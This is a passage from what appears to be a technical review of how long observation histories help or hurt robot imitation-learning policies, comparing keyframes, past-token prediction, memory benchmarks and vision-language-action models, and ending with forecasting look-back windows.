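| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past tokens | Regression, no history | Regression, history | Regression, history and past tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
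| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 64% | 31% | 40% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 19% | 78% | 74% |
| Tool Hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 14% | 40% | 41% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 48% | 51% | 63% |
| Long ALOHA | 28% | 20% | 98% | 43% | 100% | 99% |
| Long Square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 0% | 89% | 90% |

Adding history alone made the diffusion policies perform worse on all six tasks, and adding past-token prediction as well more than made up the loss on five. On four real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 15% without history and 70% with both history and past-token prediction. Policies with history alone almost never succeeded on three of the four.

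History helped the regression policies on five of six tasks even though they copied more than the expert did, and it hurt the diffusion policies every time even though they copied far less than the expert. The copycat explanation therefore can't be the general reason that long histories do harm, although excess copying may still be the reason in the driving experiments.

It is less clear what the low ratio does show, because a robot that fails by flailing is hard to predict and one that fails by staying still is easy to predict, whatever caused the failure. The ratio comes from three tasks, Square, Tool Hang and Transport, on which the plain-history diffusion policies succeeded 17%, 0% and 0% of the time. Their erratic actions could mean that they ignored the history, or equally that they relied on some incidental detail in old frames and failed once those frames looked unfamiliar. Adding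 the previous 16 actions directly to the input did not help, so the information was available but training had not taught the network to use it well.

A history intervention can test more directly whether a policy uses its memory. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers replaced a robot's history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, and left the current input unchanged. Each policy they tested then failed all 48 of its episodes, going for the other episode's target every time, so the policies were clearly acting on what their memory contained. Torne and colleagues' experiments include no such test.

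### What a policy knows on its own rollouts

Mark and colleagues examined the policy's internal workings. In their password task, a simulated robot has to type 1112134 on nine buttons that change places in every episode. The last digit typed doesn't determine the next one, because a 1 can be followed by another 1, a 2 or a 3. In their lemon task, the robot puts two lemons in a bowl and then presses a button, but the lemons become invisible once they touch the bowl. They collected 600 demonstrations of the password task and 900 of the lemon task.

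Policies given plain history did not fail as badly here as earlier work had suggested, and Mark and colleagues suspected that long action chunks were the reason. They trained one policy on the password task to predict chunks of 10 actions and another to predict chunks of 50. For each policy, they trained a *probe*, a classifier that estimates the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features. Both probes did well on expert recordings. On rollouts, the probe's error grew by a factor of 7.2 with short chunks, which left it close to guessing, and by a factor of 2.9 with long chunks.

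Shorter chunks also greatly reduced performance, but they made little difference to an *oracle* policy that received the true count as an input. So policies trained on shorter chunks had trouble extracting the count from the history. Performance depended mainly on what the policy had to predict in training. When both carried out only 10 actions at a time, a policy trained on chunks of 50 still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10.

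One plausible reason is that a short chunk usually continues a movement already under way. If the robot presses a button every 100 actions, a chunk of 10 actions includes a press about one time in ten, and a chunk of 50 about half the time. Predicting what follows a press requires knowing which digit comes next, so the count is useful far more often with long chunks.

#### A helpful-looking objective that made things worse

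Mark and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that rewarded the network's image encoder for predicting the true number of buttons pressed. The count predictions improved on held-out expert recordings, but on rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The policy's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

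"Success" here means the share of digits in the right position, and four of the seven digits are 1s. A policy that pressed only 1 would score 57%, so a score of 55.5% is not evidence of good memory. The probe results are more informative than the scores.

The result resembles the driving experiments, where held-out error and performance moved in opposite directions, but here the researchers had trained directly on the causal feature. The encoder evidently learned some other feature that correlates with the count in expert recordings but not when the robot makes mistakes. The researchers did not identify this feature.

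#### Keyframes chosen by another model

Their own method, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy the current frame and a few *keyframes*, moments at which something relevant to the task happened. These differ from Wen and colleagues' keyframes, which were moments when the expert's action was hard to predict. Once a second, a large vision-language model (Gemini 3 Pro) gets the latest wrist-camera image, the one before it and a yes-or-no question written for the task, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the keyframes are the times

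$$\{t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\},$$

so an event that lasts several seconds counts only once. The answer takes three to five seconds to arrive. In training, the researchers therefore hide any keyframe less than three seconds old, so that the policy learns to cope with the delay.

The real-robot results were as follows.

| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
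|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

The last row shows the average share of the puzzle completed. The robot finished the puzzle in only 2 of 18 attempts with keyframes, and in the same number with past-token prediction.

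Past-token prediction helped where past movements reveal how far the task has progressed, as in the mug task. It didn't help with the drawers or marshmallows, and Mark and colleagues offer a good explanation. An arm pulls away from a drawer in much the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so a network can reproduce the movement without encoding which of these happened.

With plain history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty hand, or grasped again when it already held marshmallows. Mark and colleagues interpreted this as replaying demonstrations regardless of the current image. Diffusion policies may be prone to this even without long histories. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) found that a diffusion policy shown a picture of a cat or a dog still produced an action sequence very close to one from its training data.

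#### Is coverage the bottleneck?

Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the demonstrations' coverage of possible histories, not the network or the training objective. Keyframes fit this account because a robot that misses three scoops before succeeding produces a history unlike any demonstration, but its keyframes can look much like the expert's. When the researchers probed the policies for the state of the task during rollouts, accuracy dropped sharply for those using plain history or past-token prediction but not for those using keyframes.

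Their other experiments suggest that something besides coverage matters. With the demonstrations unchanged, the auxiliary loss was still harmful and chunk length still had a large effect. Coverage explains why a wrong rule can persist through training, but not why one policy learns that rule and another, trained on the same recordings, mostly doesn't.

The comparison with plain history is also uneven. In the drawer task, the plain-history policy received five past frames covering the last 25 seconds, while the long tasks could take up to 90 seconds. A drawer that the robot opened early may have dropped out of the policy's input, whereas a keyframe stays for the whole episode. The keyframe policy also had help from a much larger model in recognizing events. For the marshmallows, however, the larger model was asked only whether the hand had just opened above the bowl. An empty-handed drop could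 therefore count as a handful, which sometimes led the robot to press the button too early.

Adding the missing histories to the training data would be a more direct test. Mark and colleagues collected up to 900 demonstrations of the mug task. With more data, the policy using plain history at first got worse, but it eventually caught up with the one using keyframes. Extra demonstrations also weaken chance correlations and make grasping easier to learn, so this result does not show that better coverage of histories caused the improvement.

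Zhang and An added pauses to the demonstrations for their counting robots, whose policies had been mistaking elapsed time for progress. The failure remained, and the policies also got worse at counting when nothing interrupted them, which suggests that missing pauses were not the whole problem. Changing the memory to skip any stretch after which the scene returned to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining. The policies started from a large pretrained model, so the result may not carry over to small ones. Still, it suggests that keyframes work partly because of how they represent the past, and that filling gaps in the data would not always have the same effect.

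### Varying context length, data and network

In a study at MIT, Agarwal and colleagues varied several of these things at once. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, using three amounts of data for each task, and tested each policy 200 times. Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the next two tasks need no memory. The last two do, because the robot must move an object to the center of a table and then return it to the side it came from. The table gives the results for the network that did best.

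| Task | Demonstrations | Context lengths in frames | Effect of a longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 1 to 20 | Worse with little data, less so with more |
| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 1 to 20 | Worse with little data, no clear drop with the most |
| Lift | 25, 50, 100 | 1 to 20 | No drop |
| Push and return | 24, 48, 96 | 4 to 80 | Worse with little data, better with more |
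| Grasp and return | 12, 24, 48 | 4 to 48 | Better with any amount |

The harmed tasks are all ones where small errors matter. Neither the length of the history nor the need for memory predicts where the harm occurs. When the robot pushes a block slightly off-center, the block starts to turn and the error grows. In the grasping task, long-context policies gripped the brick about a centimeter from where the demonstrations did, but they still succeeded because a slightly off-center grip still lifts the brick.

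This matches the separate scores for pushing and remembering, where long-context policies with few demonstrations mostly failed at the pushing. Torne and colleagues saw the same thing on real robots. Their policies without history miscounted scoops or replaced the wrong object, while those with plain history missed grasps and put things down in the wrong place.

However, short-context policies pushed the block well with the same 24 demonstrations, so the extra frames must somehow have made the pushing worse. A policy that bases its next push on an incidental detail in an old frame would also look clumsy. The memory score covers only the rollouts in which the robot finished pushing, so it leaves out those in which the pushing failed. The scores show that the policies could remember the right side but don't explain why the pushing got worse.

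A short context can cause clumsiness too. With four or eight frames of context, policies did badly at the grasping task however many demonstrations they were trained on. A robot holding a brick looks much the same on the way to the center as on the way back, so the policy switched between the two directions and ended up in positions absent from its training data. In the pushing task, the pusher's position relative to the block shows which way it is pushing, and short-context policies moved the block without difficulty, though not reliably to the correct side.

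#### The network matters as much as the data

The researchers compared three ways of feeding the history to the part of the network that removes noise.

- The first merges all frames into one long list of numbers, which then scales and shifts the network's internal signals.
- The second keeps the frames separate and lets the network weigh them by attention. This is the version in the table.
- The third, a diffusion transformer, also uses attention to read the frames but replaces the rest of the network with a transformer.

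With short contexts, the first two networks did about equally well. With long contexts and little data, attention did better, but the gap shrank as data grew. Making the two networks the same size did not change this. The transformer mostly failed, sometimes completely, and did not noticeably improve with more data. Agarwal and colleagues think this may explain why plain history did so badly in the study by Torne and colleagues, which used the same kind of transformer.

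All three networks received the same demonstrations, with the same gaps and incidental features, yet long histories made the transformer fail and did the other two limited harm. This is a serious objection to any explanation based only on the data. But the transformer may simply have been hard to train, so its failure doesn't show that it relied on false cues.

The network does not explain everything either. On the real marshmallow task, all three did about equally well with 92 frames and 100 demonstrations, while Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy had reached only 25% on their version with 250 demonstrations. The two experiments used different robots, cameras and histories. The first used 92 consecutive frames, and Mark and colleagues used four frames spread over 12 seconds.

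Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once and reported the best of up to 13 saved versions. This selection inflates the results of all the policies, and it may inflate those of the long-context policies most if they start to overfit late in training.

#### Training on mixed context lengths

To improve results with little data, the researchers trained a single policy on many context lengths. At every training step, the method draws a length at random and shows the policy only that much history. In the version that worked best with few demonstrations, training starts with the shortest length and adds longer ones until the halfway point. After that, it uses the full length 80% of the time and a random shorter one otherwise.

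With the smallest datasets, the resulting long-context policies matched the best short-context ones and did 1.25 to 2 times as well as the best policy trained only on a long context. With more data, the method did not hurt performance, but a simpler version without the gradual start worked better.

Mixing context lengths forces the policy to learn actions that work without the older frames, as history dropout does in Waymo's driving policy. History dropout did little in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but those used different tasks and networks. Mixing context lengths adds no new histories to the data, so its success is further evidence that training can reduce the harm without increasing coverage.

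### Demonstrators who remember

Long histories help most when the demonstrators themselves relied on memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used this to explain why policies usually do better when they carry out a chunk of several actions without new observations than when they observe again after every action. This is puzzling because acting without new observations should make a robot worse at correcting its errors.

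The researchers wrote a script that screws a leg onto a table, choosing each movement from only the current and previous moments. Policies trained on the script's demonstrations with two frames of context performed best when they took a new observation after every action. After the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, the policies performed best when they carried out several actions between observations, as they also did when trained on human demonstrations.

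Suppose the expert pauses for ten frames before inserting the leg. Two identical frames don't show whether the pause has lasted one frame or nine, so a policy that sees only those two and picks a new action at every frame may wait forever. A long action chunk carries the robot through the pause. A longer history would too, because it shows how long the pause has lasted. Elapsed time helps determine the expert's next action here, whereas it was a false cue for Zhang and An's counting robots.

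Expert corrections did not solve this problem. After three rounds in which the scripted expert took over shortly before failures, the two-frame policies missed fewer insertions, but those trained on the script with pauses still got stuck waiting or realigning. The new data covered the situations in which the robot failed, but two frames still could not show how long the robot had been in them. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also concludes that policies can often do without chunking, and matches chunking's performance by other means.

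With longer contexts, the best execution horizon fell to one or two actions on most tasks. On the table-leg task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-context policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6%. The difference is small for 500 test episodes each, especially since both figures are the best of many combinations. With only 200 demonstrations, long-context policies still did poorly when they took a new observation after fewer than four actions.

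Two real-robot tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, gave these success rates over 20 attempts.

| Frames of context | Pill, 2 actions per look | Pill, 8 actions per look | Slip, 2 actions per look | Slip, 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Increasing the context from two frames to eight helped considerably when the robot made frequent observations. Increasing it again to 12 seems to have undone some of the gain, but the drop was only three successful attempts on one task and two on the other. The researchers attribute it to the extra data that longer contexts need.

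In several of the experiments, including the pill task, long-context policies also did better when training stopped earlier. On the pill task, using the last saved version instead of an earlier one lowered success by up to 40%. This is good evidence of overfitting, because only the amount of training changed.

#### The exception

On one version of Push-T, a longer context made the policies substantially worse. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reason was causal confusion, made worse by the simulator's plain, bright images, in which different situations look alike. In some rollouts, the policy seemed to mistake the upper corners of the T for its base.

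In a different simulator, Push-T showed no such decline. That version had fewer demonstrations, about 160 against 300, so a shortage of data alone is unlikely to explain the decline. But the two versions differed in their physics, the network and whether the image encoder continued to train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Mistaking one part of the T for another is a failure of perception, which could happen with a single frame. Altering the policies' input history could have shown whether they had learned a false cue, but the researchers left the question for later work.

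### Does freezing the image encoder help?

The studies contradict one another on how to train the image encoder, which affects where false cues might enter. Processing many images at every training step takes a lot of computation, so Torne and colleagues trained the encoder on two-frame histories, froze it, and stored its output for every frame. Only the rest of the policy then had to train on long histories. A frozen encoder can't learn to pick out new details from old frames, whether incidental or relevant.

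Torne and colleagues regard freezing the encoder as a harmless way to save training time. On Push-T, past-token prediction worked just as well when they applied it only after freezing the encoder. On three other tasks, the frozen version matched the fully trained one in a fifth of the training time and then overtook it. However, both versions trained for two days, and the fully trained one made far fewer passes over the data in that time, so this comparison shows that freezing is efficient but doesn't establish that it makes no difference to a policy with enough time to train.

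Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder hurt performance, lowering the score in the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%. They suggest that the encoder has to extract different information from past frames than from the current one. Their frozen encoder came from a policy that had received only the current frame, while Torne and colleagues had trained theirs on two frames and a long sequence of future actions. If an encoder's training never required it to detect whether the robot had just touched a button, its output may well omit that information.

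Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse. All their plain long-context policies already predicted past actions, as the original diffusion policies had, yet some still failed. Past-action prediction alone brought no consistent benefit. Combining it with an encoder frozen after short-context training generally improved long-context policies, although freezing did not help on the push-and-return task. Agarwal and colleagues therefore credit freezing with part of Torne and colleagues' success.

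These findings are compatible if freezing the encoder limits both what the network can overfit to and what it can learn about the past. Freezing would then help when the dataset is small and the old encoder already captures what matters, and hurt when the task depends on something the encoder does not capture. The password task fits the second case. Push and return fits it less well, because the robot only has to remember where the block was, and an encoder trained to push the block should already capture its position.

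If freezing the encoder helps for the first reason, some of the harm from long histories arises because the encoder learns to pick up details of old images that happen to match the expert's actions. One could test this by changing only the background in the older frames and comparing how far the actions shift in a policy with a frozen encoder and in a fully trained one.

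## Robot policies pretrained on large and varied data

The optimistic view concerns models trained on much broader data than a thousand demonstrations of one task. In robotics, the closest equivalent is a *vision-language-action model*. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about images, and continue training it on recordings of robots. The resulting model turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", into movements.

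According to Kadam and Parsa, robot training data has grown from about 130,000 episodes for the early RT-1 to about 20,000 hours for the more recent LingBot-VLA. Variety seems to matter more than volume. RT-1's developers found this in their own tests, and Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ needed recordings from other robots and places to do well in unfamiliar homes. Neither result is about input histories.

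### Which parts use next-token training

The vision-language model learned to predict text one token at a time, and developers can train it to output movements in the same way. One method, FAST, compresses an action chunk into a short list of tokens, which the model then predicts one after another. The main alternative is *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Training blends the expert's action chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

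$$A_\tau = (1-\tau)A + \tau\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. A network $v$ then learns the direction from the actions to the noise by minimizing

$$\lVert v(A_\tau, \tau, C) - (\epsilon - A) \rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is what the network receives from the rest of the model. To act, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, a step at a time, until it reaches a usable chunk. This is not next-token training.

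The *MEM* policy has a backbone, inherited from the vision-language model, that learns to predict words and action tokens. At the same time, a separate network, the action expert, learns flow matching. Gradients from the expert do not reach the backbone because, as Kadam and Parsa explain, an untrained expert can damage what the backbone has already learned. The backbone therefore learns what to take from past images only through next-token training.

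In that respect *MEM* is a fair test of the optimistic view. But its tokens stand for words and movements, so it doesn't learn to predict what the camera will see next. The argument that a model learns more by predicting its whole input therefore applies only in part. Kadam and Parsa describe a growing group of models that do predict future observations.

### Why most models see only the present

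Most of these models use only the current observation, but this is weak evidence that long histories mislead policies, because the computation needed to process past frames would explain it just as well. Torne and colleagues report that feeding past frames into the backbone one by one soon made a model too slow to control a robot. *Efficient Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models via Static-Dynamic Disentanglement* (2026) also attributes the lack of past frames to the models' size.

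Developers have also had little to gain from adding memory. Dai, Fu and colleagues point out in *RoboMME* (2026) that policies can do well on most earlier benchmarks with only the current observation.

The time needed to process a long history is now falling. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a policy 60 seconds of video, which at first took 1.02 seconds to process at each decision. They cut this to 0.68 seconds by processing most of the history while the robot was still carrying out its previous actions. Processing a single frame takes about 0.65 seconds. If processing time was the main obstacle to using a history, many more policies should soon use one.

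### Adding memory during pretraining

*MEM* handles the recent past with images. In every fourth layer of its image encoder, each patch of the current image can also attend to the same patch in earlier frames. The encoder then passes on only its output for the current frame, so the backbone receives no more image tokens than it would without memory. The policy received six frames, one second apart, in pretraining, and up to 18 frames covering 54 seconds in later training on particular tasks.

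On tasks that need no memory, such as folding laundry and assembling boxes, the policy did as well as $\pi_{0.6}$, the same model without memory. Policies trained on small datasets often got worse when given memory they didn't need, so the result supports the optimistic view. But with ten rollouts per task, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The comparison therefore makes it unlikely that memory did severe damage, but it can't exclude a loss of a few points.

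Torne and colleagues give most of the credit to varied pretraining data. Their closest test of this compared the policy with a version that gained its memory only in later training, which did noticeably worse on memory tasks. But that version started from a $\pi_{0.6}$ model pretrained on the same varied robot data, so the experiment changed when the model got its memory, not how varied the data were. The memory added later was also trained on far fewer recordings, so it may have needed more varied recordings or just more of them.

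Good results on memory tasks also do not show which cue a policy uses. The *MEM* policy did well at the two-scoop coffee task, but the researchers report no test with added pauses or an edited history, so elapsed time may have helped it. In another task, it had to keep track of time to grill a cheese sandwich for 30 seconds to three minutes per side.

#### Learning from failed attempts

In one experiment, the robot had to open a fridge with no clear sign of which side the door opened from. The demonstrators didn't know either at first, so their recordings include wrong attempts followed by correct ones. After training on these recordings, the policy with memory was much better at changing its approach after a failed pull than the policy without memory. Like Lampinen and colleagues' expert, the demonstrators had to find out by trying, so the policy can learn from its own failed attempts in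 the same way.

#### A written memory that failed

The *MEM* policy keeps a written summary of events further back and updates it as the task progresses. A simpler version that listed all the previous sub-task instructions, up to a maximum length, did significantly worse.

They attribute this to histories missing from the demonstrations. People usually succeed on the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" normally appears once in the list. A robot that fails twice before succeeding will have "pick up bowl" in its list three times, which it rarely if ever saw in training. The summary changes only once the robot has the bowl, so it is the same no matter how many attempts the robot needed. Mark and colleagues' keyframes also seem to work partly because they leave out failed attempts.

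This counts against the optimistic view, because the model had the same broad pretraining, which even included some robot rollouts. Varied data may have protected the image memory but not this list. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by editing the list, for instance by deleting the repeats and recording whether the robot recovered.

### What memory benchmarks test

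*RoboMME* consists of 16 simulated tasks in which the correct action for identical camera images can differ depending on what happened earlier. Four tasks involve counting, such as moving a cube a set number of times, four involve tracking hidden objects, four involve picking out an object from an earlier cue, and four involve imitating a movement from a video. Each task has 100 demonstrations. These include small errors and recoveries, but Dai and colleagues discarded every episode that ended in failure.

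They trained versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ on all 16 tasks together, with these average success rates.

| What the policy receives besides the current observation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9% |
| Its past actions | 19.7% |
| Past frames, added to the backbone's input | 30.7% |
| The same past frames, fed into the action expert instead | 44.5% |

People scored 90.5% when they chose each next step and software carried it out. Adding past frames to the backbone's input improved results on 13 of the 16 tasks and made them slightly worse on the other three. Feeding the same frames into the action expert raised the average by another 14 points with the same demonstrations. Dai and colleagues think added input can interfere with what the backbone learned in pretraining. As in the experiments with small datasets, the effect of a history depends a lot on the network that receives it.

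A high score on a counting task doesn't prove that a policy counts, since Zhang and An's robots scored well while relying heavily on elapsed time.

### A minute of raw video

Yin and colleagues built a policy without a special memory module, using a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that had already learned to read video with written time stamps. On *RoboMME*, the policy receives up to 120 frames from the past 60 seconds, in order. The vision-language model first writes a sentence describing the current sub-task. A flow-matching network then generates the movements from that sentence, the model's internal features for it, and the robot's current joint positions. The history can therefore affect the movements only through the sentence and its features.

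They trained one policy per benchmark. They also rebuilt three other kinds of memory with the same backbone and demonstrations and compared them on *RoboMME*.

| Memory | What remains of the history | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Up to 120 frames, in order, with time stamps | 88.3% |
| Retrieval | Eight evenly spaced frames, without order or time stamps | 31.5% |
| Compression | A summary of 64 tokens | 22.6% |
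| Recurrent state | 16 tokens, updated at each decision | 20.6% |

The policy with the most history did best by far, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer histories are inherently harmful. But the margin is partly due to weak baselines. The retrieval version doesn't search for relevant frames and has no information about their order. The raw-video policy also failed when the researchers shuffled its frames on two other tasks. Dai and colleagues' best version, which used a different backbone, reached 44.5%, well above all three rebuilt baselines.

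History beyond what a task needed also did little harm. In one task from another benchmark, the robot covers three colored blocks and then uncovers them in a fixed order, which requires remembering an event from about 25 seconds earlier. The robot failed with a 15-second window and succeeded with a 30-second one. With the full 60 seconds, it still succeeded 98% of the time.

On LIBERO, a standard benchmark of general tasks, the policy scored 97.5% with 30 seconds of history. Strong policies without memory score about the same, so there is no sign of a large loss. However, Yin and colleagues compared the policy with other published systems, not with the same model without a history. A small loss is still possible, since at least one system that uses only the current frame has scored 98.5%.

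#### Editing the history

To find out what the policy was using, the researchers ran history interventions at particular decisions, changing only the earlier video.

In one test, the robot had to move a cube a set number of times. Graying out the frames that showed one completed repetition changed the policy's sentence from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot moved the cube once more than it should have. Graying out a matching stretch of video with no repetition did not change the count.

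Graying out frames leaves the history the same length, so a policy that relied only on elapsed time would have kept its count. This policy must therefore have been using the events themselves. The second edit shows that gray frames alone did not disrupt its count.

Other edits had similarly specific effects.

| Task | Edit | Result | Comparison edit that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncover blocks by color | Gray out the moment when the robot covered the red block | Robot chooses the wrong cover | Gray out irrelevant frames |
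| Uncover blocks by color | Insert video of the red block going under a different cover | Robot chooses that cover | Insert video of it going under the same cover |
| Remember a color | Gray out the color cue | Robot chooses the wrong color | Gray out irrelevant frames |
| Repeat a pattern | Replace a demonstration that starts forward with one that starts to the right | Robot moves right | Insert another demonstration with the same first move |

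In the color task, inserting a red cue in place of a magenta one also made the robot grasp the red block. The insertions are especially informative because they led to a different, predictable action, whereas damage to the video could have caused any mistake.

#### What the edits leave open

The main text describes individual cases and doesn't report how often the edits worked. The edits also cover only some of the cues a policy could use. Graying out a whole repetition removes both the cube's movement and the arm's, so the policy could be counting the arm's trips. If so, it would count a trip made with an empty gripper as a repetition, as Mark and colleagues' marshmallow robot sometimes did. Inserting a failed attempt into the video would test this.

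The policy could still rely partly on elapsed time. Setting all the time stamps to zero made it substantially worse at a task that involves counting button presses, but did not affect its performance on the block-covering task. The researchers conclude that time stamps help the policy count. The time stamps could help it separate one press from the next, or the policy could be judging the count partly by the clock. All-zero time stamps are also unlike anything in training, so they may simply have confused the policy. Adding pauses, or running the clock slightly fast as Zhang and An did, would be a better test.

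The sub-task labels are a bigger complication. To train the policy to write its sentences, Yin and colleagues had a large vision-language model describe the sub-task at each point in each demonstration. For the repetition task, the sentences include the count, so training taught the policy the causal feature directly, and it did not have to discover that feature by imitating movements.

Dai and colleagues' results suggest how much such labels could help. When they gave a policy the correct sub-task and the object's location at every step, it scored 84.1% without any other memory. Much of the benchmark therefore depends on identifying the right next step, which a policy can learn from the labels.

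The three rebuilt rivals had the same labels and did badly, so labels are not enough by themselves. Mark and colleagues also found that training on the correct count could make a policy worse. But Yin and colleagues kept the labels in all their comparisons, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn to use a minute of video without them. The success of *SimpleMemVLA* is good evidence that a long history need not mislead a policy, but much weaker evidence that next-token training on varied data was the reason it succeeded.

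The policy also has to cope with its own mistakes during rollouts, and it seems to do so fairly well. After training on 180 demonstrations, it completed the block-covering task on a physical robot in 35 of 60 attempts. It failed mainly because of errors in carrying out movements, such as unsuccessful grasps. The researchers observed that the policy could still identify which cover hid which block after a failed grasp.

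### Do pretrained models use their history at all?

A policy could also avoid false cues by ignoring its history. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether three published models do this, without training them further: two versions of Octo, which receives the previous frame as well as the current one, and CronusVLA-0.5B. They used 250 pairs of earlier and current frames from robot recordings.

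Liao and Cao first trained a simple probe to recover the previous scene from the features that each model computes from the past. For the smaller Octo, the probe explained 39% of the variation, but most of this information was also in the current frame. After they subtracted what the current frame could predict, the probe explained at most 2% for either version of Octo and nothing for CronusVLA.

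They then swapped in the past features from another episode and measured how far the action shifted. Octo's action shifted more when the current frame was completely black. At the first layer of the smaller version, the shift was 0.48 with a black frame and 0.36 with a normal one. By the middle of the network, it was below 0.05 in both cases. Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses its history only as a fallback, though their numbers are less clear-cut. CronusVLA routinely relied on its history, but less so when the current frame was black.

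If larger models behave similarly, broad pretraining may reduce the harm from false cues partly because policies make little use of their history. The recordings could cause this, since an expert's next movement seldom depends on anything missing from the current frame. But Octo's history is a single extra frame, and the largest of these models has only half a billion parameters. A simple probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. *SimpleMemVLA* clearly uses its history on tasks that require it.

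### Where adding history still hurts

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Forcing* that history can still harm a policy with a pretrained backbone. When they added seven past frames, covering 2.8 seconds, to a policy built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, average success on LIBERO fell from 90.7% to 88.2%.

The harm disappeared with more training. After the policies had processed ten times as many examples, counting repeats, the one with history scored 97.4% and the one without scored 96.6%. Both were trained on the same benchmark's demonstrations, so more varied data can't explain the recovery.

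The researchers also shut off the history in a trained policy by closing a gate between it and the rest of the network. In the policy with less training, this raised success by only 0.3 points, leaving it about two points below the policy that had never had a history. The content of old frames was therefore doing little to lower its success. Training with a history seems to have left the rest of the network slightly worse, although a difference this small could also be chance variation between training runs.

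Training had added very little to the history features. Ding and colleagues tried to recover the gripper's recent movement from them and did no better than with an untrained network. To fix this, they trained these features, and those for the current frame, to match the output of a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from video. With the shorter training, this raised success to 93.6%. Closing the gate now lowered success by 5.4 points, so the policy had begun to use its history.

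Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Effect Memory Pretraining for Robot Manipulation*, report a similar benefit in a small diffusion policy without large-scale pretraining. Increasing its input from one frame to 16 lowered success at placing a shoe from 52% to 40%, though this is a difference of only three rollouts out of 25. Using a compact memory that was first trained to fill in missing images and actions raised success to 76%.

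In both studies, the policy benefited when its memory learned from something besides the expert's next action. The more successful large policies also had this kind of extra training. *SimpleMemVLA* had its sub-task labels, and *MEM*'s pretraining included captioning videos, which requires attention to earlier frames. This extra training may matter as much as the variety of the data. Success rose when Ding and colleagues added it without changing the data, but the experiments with *SimpleMemVLA* and *MEM* did not separate its effect from that of varied data.

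## Longer training windows without feedback: forecasting and language-model training

Robot experiments can rarely show how much harm comes from a longer history and how much comes from feedback. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem. A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity use from last month's receives the true figures the next day, whatever it predicted. (Some forecasters build a long forecast step by step from their own predictions, which introduces a little feedback.) Similarly, when researchers test a language model on text that people wrote, its predictions don't change the text it receives. If a longer history still makes such a model worse, feedback is not the reason.

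However, these tests rely on held-out error, and a cue built into the recordings lowers that error. When a longer history raises held-out error, the cause is more likely to be chance correlations, dilution, difficulty in training, or a change in the data between the training and test periods than such a cue.

### Forecasters trained on small datasets

Forecasting researchers call the stretch of history that a model receives its look-back window. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, varied it from 24 to 720 steps for several transformers designed for forecasting. When the models had to predict the next 720 steps, their errors stayed about the same or grew as the window got longer. The researchers compared them with very simple models that compute each future value as a weighted sum of the past ones:

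$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_{h,i}\, x_{t-i+1},$$

where $L$ is the context length. These models improved considerably with longer windows on the same data. The older values therefore did contain useful information, and the transformers failed to benefit from it.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues think the transformers overfitted to noise. On daily exchange rates, shuffling the input values changed the average error of three transformers by only about 0.1%, but raised the simple model's error by 27%. The transformers were evidently not using the order of the values. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer in a power grid, however, shuffling raised the errors of two of the three transformer models by more than half, so those two did use the order there.

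The researchers doubted that a shortage of data was the cause. When they cut the training data for road traffic from about 12,300 hours to 8,760, errors fell in most cases. This is a weak test, because they removed less than a third of an already small dataset and did not check whether the best window had changed.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, varied the amount of data and the window together. For each amount of data, the error fell and then rose as the window grew, and the best window got longer as they added data. Their theory splits the loss into Bayes risk and approximation loss, the same split that *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* makes for language models. When data are scarce, they assume that a model can do little better than find the most similar window in its training data and predict a similar continuation. If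 describing a window takes $d$ independent numbers and the training data contain $D$ windows, the approximation loss is roughly proportional to

$$d\,D^{-2/d}.$$

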